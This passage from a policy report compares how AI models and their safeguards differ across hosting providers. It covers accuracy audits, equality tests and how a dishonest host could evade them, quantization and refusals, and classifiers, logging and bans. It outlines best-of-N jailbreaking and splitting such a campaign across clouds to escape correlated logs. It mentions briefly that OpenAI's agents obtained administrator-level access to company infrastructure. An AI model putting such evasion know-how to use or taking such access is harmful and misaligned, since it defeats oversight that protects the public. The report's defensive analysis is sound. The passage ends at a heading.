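The competition has 30 problems, so a gap of 3.3 points is a single problem and is weak evidence of a real difference. Azure's gap of four problems arose because Microsoft was using an old version of vLLM, a popular inference engine, that ignored the setting for reasoning effort. Customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed this within days of the comparison, which suggests it had not known about the problem. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its low score. The cause of Amazon's gap was still unknown when Willison wrote.

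A year later the company made this a standing measurement. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August with three open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b and two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each one, it runs the official weights on its own machines according to the developer's instructions. It then gives every host and this reference copy the same three tests:

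- tool calling, with 500 questions asked three times
- scientific reasoning, with 250 questions asked ten times
- recall from long documents, with 25 questions asked ten times

The index converts each of the three scores to a percentage of the reference score and takes their plain average. A host is at parity if its result falls within the 95% confidence interval of the reference, with allowance for chance in both sets of runs.

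Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, while the reference scored 37%. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference or less on scientific reasoning, because they cut the model off before it finished. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

The average can hide a serious fault. A host that scores 22% on tool calling has kept about 59% of the reference score on that test. If it matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be about 86%, which looks like a small loss even though the host would be a poor choice for running an agent. Artificial Analysis leaves endpoints below 90% out of at least one chart that compares hosts on cost and speed. Parity is also easier to reach when the confidence interval is wide, and the long-document test was the most susceptible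 to this because it had only 25 questions. An update on 9 November narrowed those intervals and added two models.

### Checks that developers give to hosts

Developers of open-weight models care how hosts run them because users blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores and traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company then fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 on its own service whenever the model reasons. It still found widespread gaps between its service and outside hosts.

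Moonshot responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks, five of which anyone can run on a host. A host must first show that it enforces the right settings. The next two checks cover visual input, first with a five-minute test of reading text in images and then with a harder test on varied pictures. The fourth is the maths competition, whose long answers expose memory faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss. The fifth measures whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format. Moonshot has not released the sixth, a full coding task. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot's own service scores 98.4% on the maths.

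OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss is less demanding. Its quick test makes a series of tool calls. A host should produce no invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k, which requires only one attempt to succeed, and a stricter measure that requires every attempt to succeed. OpenAI calls this a smoke test and also recommends running the maths competition, GPQA and HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. If a host's results are "similar" to OpenAI's published ones, it is probably running the model correctly. OpenAI doesn't define "similar" in the guide, which leaves much to the host's judgement.

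Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix faults before launch, and has promised a public leaderboard. A developer could also require a passing score in its hosting contracts. But many hosts of open-weight models have no contract with the developer, so bad publicity is the main pressure on them.

Neither developer's checks nor Artificial Analysis's index tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, so a host could in principle pass them all with a version of the model that refuses much less.

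### Faults on Anthropic's own servers

Outsiders do not have a closed model's weights, so they cannot build a reference copy and must depend on what the developer discloses. The most detailed disclosure of this kind is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic served Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three kinds of chip, each needing its own optimisations. In August and September 2025 three faults overlapped.

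| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to Sonnet 4 sent to servers meant for very long inputs | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at peak | Under 0.0004% |
| Wrong tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Three models, for four to nine days | None | None |
| Bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models | None | None |

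The developer's own customers fared worst. The problem was also more widespread than the 16% figure alone would indicate. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go to those servers too, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

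Anthropic's regular tests did not catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still gets the right answer. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Anthropic has since promised to use more sensitive tests and to run quality tests continuously on the live service. Its account covers quality, not refusals, so it is no evidence that the faults made Claude less safe. But it shows that a developer with full control of its model can serve a damaged version for weeks.

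### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A customer can't tell whether two endpoints run the same model by asking both the same question at temperature zero and comparing the answers word for word. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions for each of two small models to several hosts and to their own copies. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in chips and software. Asking the model its name doesn't work either, because a host can instruct it to give any name.

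Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the whole spread of answers. An auditor asks each endpoint the same prompts several times and counts how many tokens match, position by position, between pairs of answers. If both endpoints serve the same model, answers from different endpoints should match about as often as answers from the same one. The statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

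MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to a prompt, z and z′ are two of the host's answers, k is the number of matching positions, and E is the average over all such pairs and prompts. Suppose the reference answers are "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", and the host's are "a cat sat down" and "a cat lay down". The two reference answers match in three places, as do the host's two. The four pairs of one reference answer and one host answer match in 3, 2, 2 and 1 places, an average of 2. The discrepancy is therefore 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. For identical models, it would be about zero on average.

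Four answers are too few to show whether the endpoints differ, so the auditor needs to know how large a discrepancy chance can produce. One method is to shuffle the answers between the two endpoints many times and recalculate the discrepancy each time. If the real discrepancy is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the endpoints are the same, at the usual 5% level.

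In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, so it would catch the typical alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together, and the authors did not share the work with any host before publication.

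A failed test does not necessarily mean that the host's version is worse, because the discrepancy was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy. The test also can't distinguish a hidden substitution from an unusual but legitimate setting. But it doesn't require access to the model's weights, so an auditor could compare a cloud's endpoint for a closed model with the developer's own API, or compare an endpoint's current outputs with those from a month earlier.

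#### How a host could evade it

The simplest way for a host to evade detection is to substitute another model on only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with those from a quantized copy. When 20% came from the copy, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from an 8-bit copy. That is much lower than the median detection rate reported by Gao and colleagues, though their figure also covers cruder changes.

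A host could also recognise an audit. Auditors tend to reuse famous benchmark questions or send the same prompt many times, and a dishonest host could send those requests to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. This defeats any test with predictable prompts, including the accuracy tests described earlier. Log-probabilities give an auditor a stronger signal than text does, but hosts can stop providing them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware attestation, in which the chip certifies what it is running, though a host has to agree to offer it.

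*API-TAIL* deals with partial substitution by looking for individual odd answers. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and scores each of the host's answers by how improbable it is under that model. Honest settings shift the scores of the whole batch, so the auditor first finds the temperature that best centres them. An answer is suspect if its score is more than three standard deviations above the model's expected score, and the host fails the audit if too many answers are suspect. The researchers set the limit on suspect answers by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations for each set-up.

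The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test used 200 requests and detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Under the same rules, model equality testing caught none of the substitutions. However, this comparison comes from a company promoting its own method, and model equality testing was given fewer answers to each prompt than its designers intended.

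The new test can also miss the substitution of an older release of the same model. In one set-up, the substitute was the previous release, served by the developer's own platform with default settings. The test never detected it at a 10% substitution rate and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. An older release may lack the latest safety training, so a missed substitution could affect safety as well as value for money. The test also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

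In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Judging by the style of the answers, 11 of the 24 looked like a different model from the one requested. At two of the resellers, requests for GPT-5 produced answers that resembled those of GLM-4, a small open-weight model. These resellers break the developers' terms, so the results are weak evidence about authorised clouds, but some published safety research relies on the resellers' answers.

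### Whether refusals and resistance to misuse vary

The most direct evidence on quantization and refusals comes from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which compared six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in several compressed formats. In nine cases, a host that checked only the compressed model's quality would have missed a loss of safety, because quality stayed within two points of the original or rose while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

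| Format | Bits | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell by at least 10 points | Largest change in refusal rate, scored by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

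The quantization method seems to matter at least as much as the number of bits. One 4-bit format hardly changed refusals, while the other two caused most of the large losses. A customer who learns only that a host uses "4-bit weights" therefore knows little about the effect on safety.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to frontier models. The largest fall, 68 points, was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Kadadekar worked alone, and AI judges scored the answers. The quality measures mostly check how closely an answer resembles a reference text. The worst-hit model's score on one of them rose by eight points after compression, so it is doubtful that the measure tracked quality at all. A host that ran a proper accuracy test might have noticed that something was wrong.

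*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds no consistent effect from quantizing a model after training. In one study, moderate quantization seemed to make models harder to jailbreak. Another found that larger models behaved more consistently across methods than small ones, which is reassuring because commercial hosts mostly compete over large models. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that compression can strengthen or weaken refusals.

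The inference engine can change how a model behaves even when the weights are identical. Pape and colleagues gave models a set of jailbreak prompts on different engines, and the success rate against the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by 8.9 points. That model also had the largest swings in accuracy, so some models may be more sensitive to the engine than others. The researchers ran every engine themselves under controlled conditions, which let them isolate the engine's effect, but they did not measure how much commercial hosts differ.

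Zhang and colleagues compared official APIs with commercial resellers, though only unofficial ones. They used four kinds of jailbreak and scored how harmful each answer was from 0 to 1. Under an attack that scrambles the letters of a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's own API and about 0.67 through all three resellers. Under another attack, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 on the official API. The reseller's score is double, but with 100 prompts and scores this low, the difference could come from one or two answers.

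The resellers' versions of Gemini may have scored lower on harmfulness because they worked less well, not because they were safer. They got only about 37% on a medical exam where the official version got 84%. A model has to unscramble the request before it can give a harmful answer, and a weaker or badly configured model may fail at that step. If hosts repaired their set-ups, harmfulness could rise along with accuracy. A matching fingerprint also doesn't ensure matching performance. Zhang and colleagues' fingerprinting method correctly recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, even though its accuracy on the medical exam was less than half the official version's.

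Refusal rates across services are also hard to interpret because some refusals come from classifiers outside the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared how frontier models respond to questions about biological research, and Anthropic's service refused far more than any other. Nearly all of its strict refusals carried the same policy code, so the paper attributes the refusals to the route by which customers reach the model rather than to the weights. A host that served the same weights without those classifiers might refuse much less.

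Quantization and inference engines can change the safety of small models, sometimes drastically, and unofficial resellers behave unpredictably. This does not mean that an authorised cloud's version of a frontier model is less safe than the developer's. Good accuracy scores cannot show whether it is. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

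Equality tests are more useful here, because two endpoints that give the same spread of answers to every prompt must also refuse equally often. Nobody can test every prompt, but tampering with a model tends to change its answers to unrelated prompts too. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code, their test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

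### How many prompts a comparison needs

A direct comparison of refusals would be better still, but it needs more prompts than most safety benchmarks contain. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests on the developer's service and 97% on another host, the second host lets through three times as many harmful requests, even though the refusal rates differ by only two percentage points.

The usual formula for the number of prompts per host is:

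n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two refusal rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.99 and 0.97, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0291 = 0.039. Dividing by 0.02², or 0.0004, gives 97.5, and multiplying that by about 7.85 gives about 765 prompts for each host.

| Refusal rates to tell apart | Prompts per host |
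|---|---|
| 99% and 90% | About 97 |
| 99% and 97% | About 765 |
| 99.9% and 99.7% | About 7,800 |

Zhang and colleagues used 100 and 50 prompts, enough to reveal a collapse but not a moderate weakening. Even if two hosts had the same true refusal rate of 98%, their results on 100 prompts each would differ by two or more failures over 40% of the time. Comparing hosts takes more prompts when the model is well protected, because its failures are rarer.

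Comparing many hosts also raises the number of prompts needed for each one. An auditor who checks ten hosts against a reference at the 5% level has up to about a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one honest host. To keep the overall risk near 5%, the auditor could test each host at the 0.5% level, which takes about 1,300 prompts per host to detect the same two-point gap.

Using the same prompts on every host helps because some requests are harder to refuse than others. In the best case, where the weaker host fails every prompt that the stronger one fails, plus some others, about 390 prompts would be enough. Running 100 prompts eight times each would not replace 800 different prompts.

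The requests would cost little. In *API-TAIL*, 200 requests to models with around 30 billion parameters cost less than 16 cents, and at that rate 765 would cost about 60 cents. Scoring the answers accurately is harder. Kadadekar's two AI judges disagreed on about 10% of the answers they both scored, five times the gap an auditor would be looking for, so people would have to check at least the apparent failures by hand.

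## Which safeguards run on which host

A model's trained refusals are only one of its protections. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Fable differs from Mythos in having additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. A host that ran Fable without them would be giving its customers something close to Mythos.

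Customers can reach Fable through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic classes Fable and Mythos as covered models, its term for models capable enough to need extra protection. Anthropic's *Covered Models* promises that its policies "follow the model" to every platform. The policies are largely the same across platforms, but the company that carries them out and some of the details vary.

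### A harmful request from start to finish

The first safeguard against misuse of Fable, such as writing malware, is a check on the customer. On Bedrock, the customer must choose a setting that lets AWS keep prompts and answers and have its staff read them. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock otherwise rejects every request to Fable. Google Cloud asks customers to consent to a safety addendum once for each project. Security professionals with a legitimate need can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for permission to do work that the safeguards would normally block.

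A classifier then reads the request and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category, such as building exploits. If the classifier misses a forbidden request, the model may still refuse it because of its training. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the next version of the model, notes that the charge for a blocked request depends partly on whether output had started.

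If the malware gets through anyway, the remaining layers act afterward. The host stores the exchange, automated systems search stored traffic for signs of abuse, and a person may read what these systems flag. The host can then suspend the account.

The table shows who operates each layer for Fable 5 on four services and for gpt-oss on an independent host. A dash marks an unknown.

| Layer | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry | Independent host of gpt-oss |
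|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Anthropic | AWS; Anthropic for its cyber programme | Google; Anthropic for its cyber programme | Microsoft for login and billing; Anthropic for its cyber programme | Host's choice |
| Classifier on the request | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifier; AWS probably runs it | Anthropic's classifier; operator — | Anthropic | Host's choice |
| Model's own refusal | Anthropic's training | Anthropic's training | Anthropic's training | Anthropic's training | OpenAI's training, which a host can undo |
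| Classifier on the answer | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifier; AWS probably runs it | Anthropic's classifier; operator — | Anthropic | Host's choice |
| Logging | Anthropic | AWS | Google, which shares the data with Anthropic | Anthropic | Host's choice |
| Human review of flagged traffic | Anthropic | AWS | Google; Anthropic's part — | Anthropic | Host's choice |
| Suspension | Anthropic | AWS | Google; Anthropic's part — | Anthropic; Microsoft's part — | Host's choice |

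The Google column covers the form of Claude that Google manages. Google Cloud also sells a form that Anthropic manages.

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists Fable only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so on Foundry Microsoft is the seller and Anthropic the host. Some smaller Claude models can run on Azure's machines, but Anthropic still operates them and reviews the flagged content. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on the same platform, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), and an older version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* names authorised Microsoft employees as the reviewers of flagged prompts. A Foundry customer who switches from an OpenAI model to Claude therefore also changes which company does the monitoring.

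### Differences in the blocking layer

AWS gives model developers no access to the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models, so AWS probably runs Anthropic's classifiers itself. Anthropic can design a better classifier, but it needs AWS to install it.

Updates have reached some platforms before others. On 6 August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own apps and platform, with Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry "to follow". Until the update reached them, the same biology question could get different results on different platforms. The delay also affected Foundry, where Anthropic runs the model, so a division of duties between companies cannot fully explain it.

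The platforms also differ in what happens after a block. On its own API, Anthropic can automatically pass the request to a less capable Claude model, which may answer it. In June, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed this feature as unavailable on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, where the customer's own software has to handle the retry. This difference probably affects convenience more than safety, because the second model has its own protections. But anyone counting refusals across platforms could easily mistake a fallback answer for a failure to block.

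Customers can add their own filters. AWS sells Bedrock Guardrails, which screens for hate speech, violence, attempts to manipulate the model and other problems, at thresholds the customer sets. A company can use it to control what its own users do, but it does not protect against a customer who wants malware, because that customer can leave it off.

### Who sees the logs

Hosts keep logs because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A log would show that the 300 requests were part of a single campaign, which a classifier that judges requests one at a time would miss.

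Hosts keep different amounts of traffic, even for the same model. The table draws on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, both as they stood in November 2026.

| Model and host | What the host may keep | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS, for flagged traffic |
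| GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | Traffic that a classifier flags, up to 30 days | — |
| Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Google Cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google, for flagged prompts |
| Google's most restricted models on Google Cloud | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Google, but by default not for customers with a Master Agreement |
| Google's other models on Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days; by default none for customers with a Master Agreement | Google, for flagged prompts |
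| gpt-oss on Bedrock | Exempt from the rule for OpenAI's other models | — |

Astra is the clearest example of a gap between hosts. If every request in a campaign looks innocent, the classifier on Bedrock flags none of them, so under this rule AWS keeps no traffic to search for a pattern. Google would have the whole campaign on file. OpenAI's own monitoring can pause many Astra conversations in progress, but AWS calls its analysis of retained traffic "offline", so it happens after the model has answered.

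The amount of Fable traffic is the same on every platform, but different people read it. Anthropic keeps the data from its own service and lets a small group of approved reviewers read it, mainly when automated systems flag something, with a tamper-proof record of each access. On Google Cloud, customers must agree to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic. AWS doesn't share this data with Anthropic, so AWS staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires as a condition of access on Bedrock.

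If an attacker split the 300 variations evenly among Anthropic's platform, Google Cloud and Bedrock, the chance of success would still be 95%. Anthropic could connect the 200 requests sent through its own platform and Google Cloud if it linked the accounts. AWS would see only the 100 sent through Bedrock, and nobody would have all 300. Anthropic argues for keeping data because serious misuse can stretch across many sessions and accounts, and the same argument applies to misuse that stretches across hosts.

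The rules have also changed quickly. On 3 June 2026 AWS still described Bedrock's abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review. Six days later Fable launched, and customers who wanted it had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had broken its promise to keep model developers away from customers' data and had given security teams no warning. By late October AWS had replaced the sharing requirement with review by its own staff. This gave customers more privacy but removed one way for Anthropic to spot attackers who also use its other platforms. The June page had also allowed AWS to give model developers classifier metrics, which are figures about detected abuse without the text, but the November page no longer mentions this.

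### Who can ban a customer

AWS starts by emailing the address on the customer's account to ask about the suspected misuse. If the customer doesn't reply or comply, AWS may suspend access to one model or to the whole of Bedrock. Google may ask the customer for an explanation, and can cut off the customer's other Google Cloud services as well as the model. For a company that runs its business on Google Cloud, that is a much heavier penalty than losing access to a model.

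Neither company's abuse-monitoring rules describe telling other hosts about a suspension. A user banned by AWS could therefore try Google Cloud or Anthropic's own platform, unless the companies share names privately. Anthropic is in the best position to notice a returning user, because it runs Fable on its own platform and on Foundry and receives the data from Google. It says its enforcement systems apply to all traffic, but on Bedrock it would need AWS to tell it what happened.

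Even a shared list of banned customers would not stop everyone. Anthropic reports that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, so the account is in the victim's name.

### Zero data retention and other exemptions

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the host does not store prompts or answers after handling a request. Classifiers still check each request and the model can still refuse, but nobody can search past traffic for patterns or read a suspicious exchange afterwards.

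Anthropic does not offer ZDR for covered models by default. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers after banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses objected. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search them for misuse, and any warnings go to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the material. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

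Warning the organisation should work well when an outsider steals a bank's credentials or an employee goes rogue, because the bank wants to catch them. It offers much less protection if the organisation itself is the attacker, since the warning then goes to the people responsible. Anthropic limits this risk by deciding which organisations are eligible.

The new system is rolling out in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with ZDR, though on Bedrock only until 31 December. Until then, some customers can use one of the most capable models available with no stored record of their use. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires members to allow data retention, but Anthropic lets organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos join with ZDR. These organisations have fewer blocks on hacking requests and no logs to check, so safety depends heavily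 on how well Anthropic vetted them.

The decision about who gets an exemption does not always belong to the host:

- Anthropic decides who is eligible for ZDR on Claude models, even when AWS runs them.
- AWS takes requests for ZDR on OpenAI's models through its account teams and evaluates them in coordination with the developer.
- Google requires the developer's approval for ZDR on the outside models it monitors most closely. For its own ordinary models, it exempts customers with a Master Agreement by default.
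- Microsoft lets customers with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, apply for weaker content filters or reduced abuse monitoring on the models it sells directly. Some advanced models have stricter criteria.

Microsoft has acknowledged that detection may be less accurate without human review. None of these companies has published an estimate of the difference. Such an estimate would help customers and regulators judge whether an exemption is worth the risk.

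### Government use

Anthropic offers Claude for American government work through Google Cloud and through Bedrock, including in AWS's separate government regions. Both services have FedRAMP High authorisation, which federal agencies need for their most sensitive unclassified data, and Bedrock also meets the military's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These approvals cover how securely a cloud stores and processes government information, not whether a model refuses harmful requests or whether anyone reviews suspicious ones. They do not extend to secret networks.

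Limits on military use have mostly been a contract issue. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Anthropic supports lawful national security work except mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to drop these exceptions in a dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic expected any formal penalty to affect only contract work for the department, not its commercial customers.

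A usage rule can be enforced only if someone can check for violations. On a classified network, Anthropic's ordinary staff could not read the logs, so the company would probably depend on the department or a few cleared employees to report a violation. Classifiers running on the network could still block individual requests, but surveillance is hard to recognise from a single request, because a request to summarise a list of phone calls looks much the same whether or not the people on the list are under lawful investigation.

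### What OpenAI can require for gpt-oss

A developer that releases open weights loses control of nearly every layer of safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access. Businesses that deploy the models may need to build their own equivalents of the safeguards on OpenAI's service. OpenAI called the document a model card rather than a system card, the term it uses for Astra, because other organisations would decide how to protect the systems they built.

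OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy, but it can't enforce the policy without knowing who broke it. The larger model fits on a single 80 GB chip and the smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory, about as much as many laptops have, so someone banned by every host could still run either one privately.

OpenAI influenced the models mainly before publication, when it filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, from the training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. The filtering is harder to undo than the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, reports that further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo safety training.

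OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the weights by training gpt-oss-120b for harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" capability level in either area. In most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model nearly matched the trained version without special training of its own.

This makes the missing safeguards easier to defend for gpt-oss and helps justify AWS's decision to exempt it from the retention rule for OpenAI's other models. But the argument holds only for models that would be tolerable with no safeguards at all. If an open-weight model had Fable's abilities, a responsible host could still add classifiers and keep logs, but an attacker would avoid that host.

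### How to compare blocked requests across platforms

The comparisons above covered unofficial resellers or different models, so they don't show whether authorised clouds block the same requests. Sending the same requests to one model, such as Fable 5, on Anthropic's platform, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry would test this much more directly.

The researchers would send identical prompts to all four platforms on the same day, from new accounts without exemptions or optional filters. They would turn off automatic fallback so that a weaker model's answers were not counted as Fable's. The prompts should include harmless biology and security questions as well as harmful ones, because a host that blocked everything would otherwise look safest. They would need about 800 harmful prompts per platform to detect the two-point gap calculated earlier.

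For each prompt, the researchers would record which layer stopped it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a classifier block as a normal response with a special label and a category, while a refusal by the model is ordinary text, so the two can be told apart. If the classifiers blocked the same prompts on every host but the model's own refusals varied, the hosting set-up would be the more likely cause. If the classifiers blocked different prompts on different hosts, the researchers could check whether one host had an older version and repeat the test after the next update.

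Monitoring needs a separate test. With the companies' permission, a red team could spread a harmless imitation of a jailbreak campaign across several hosts and measure how long each one took to notice, who received the warning and whether a suspension on one platform affected another. Without permission, an account that sent hundreds of harmful requests might be suspended before the study ended. But hosts that knew about the test might watch more carefully while it ran. The companies could reduce this problem by agreeing to a period of several months without learning the exact dates.

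### Local rules or a common minimum

Hosts have good reasons to handle data differently. Privacy and professional rules often limit who may see legal files, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. According to Microsoft's older documentation for Azure OpenAI, the reviewers of European deployments were in the European Economic Area, which is sensible for customers there. InfoQ quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, banned Claude on Foundry because of where the data might go. In late November, Anthropic's documentation still listed only worldwide or American processing on Foundry, with no European data zone. Even Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

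Some work also needs looser filters. AWS gives the examples of law enforcement analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes about people in crisis. A filter that blocks violent or suicidal language would stop them from doing their jobs.

The case for a common minimum is that an attack does the same harm whichever cloud the attacker used. Attackers can choose the host with the weakest safeguards, so strict monitoring on three platforms may achieve little if a fourth offers the same model without it. Hosts also compete for customers who dislike monitoring, which puts pressure on all of them to require less of it.

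These positions conflict less than they seem, because most of the privacy objections concern who holds the data and who reads it. A common rule could leave those choices to the host and customer, while requiring the current classifiers and some search for patterns over time. Anthropic is attempting this with customer-held logs, and promises equivalent controls on all three large clouds. The rule could keep exemptions for specialist work, with the same vetting on each platform.

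A requirement to share bans would be harder to justify to customers. A company that one host wrongly suspended could lose access everywhere, and hosts would have to tell competitors about their own customers. Sharing only serious, confirmed cases and giving customers a right to appeal would reduce the harm, but an attacker could then keep using other hosts while the first one investigated.

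## Protecting model weights and restricted access at outside firms

Classifiers, logs and customer checks only work on people who use the model through its host, so someone who steals the weights can run it without any of them. Someone who gets an unauthorised login to a restricted model avoids the vetting that should have kept them out. Either can happen at an outside firm, where the developer has less control than over its own staff.

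### What an outside firm may hold

Hosts have the weights. Most evaluators don't, but they have logins to unreleased models and large numbers of transcripts.

| What leaks | Who may hold it | What an outsider gains | Whether the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hosts | The whole model, without safeguards or monitoring | No |
| Use of a restricted model | Evaluators, early customers, suppliers | The model's abilities, and answers that could help train a copy | It can close the account, but not recover the answers |
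| Transcripts | Evaluators, hosts | Dangerous answers, working jailbreaks, clues about training | No |
| Credentials | All of them | Whatever the account could reach | Yes, once somebody notices |

Losing the weights is the worst of these risks. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but says running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. Such a loss is permanent. In early 2023, after Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

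Even harmless-looking transcripts can reveal a developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to pass on some techniques. A transcript that includes a model's raw reasoning could probably do the same.

Stolen credentials are often only the first step in an attack. RAND notes that outside auditors may have privileged access to a developer's internal network, so a thief with an auditor's login could start the next step from inside that network.

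### Why the least secure copy matters most

A developer's own security cannot protect a copy of the weights stored elsewhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer and two large clouds each have a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and a smaller host has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.9, or about 12.7%. Halving the developer's risk reduces the total only to 12.2%, while halving the smaller host's risk reduces it to 7.8%.

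This applies only to firms with equivalent access. An evaluator that can send prompts but has no copy of the weights cannot lose them, though poor security can still let an unauthorized person use the model.

An AI developer may have weaker security than some of the outside firms it uses. Large cloud companies have guarded data centres and long experience with serious attackers, while OpenAI's agents got administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure in July 2026. Small evaluators are a more obvious worry, because a firm with 30 or 40 employees can hardly run a security department like a cloud company's.

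### The Mythos Preview case

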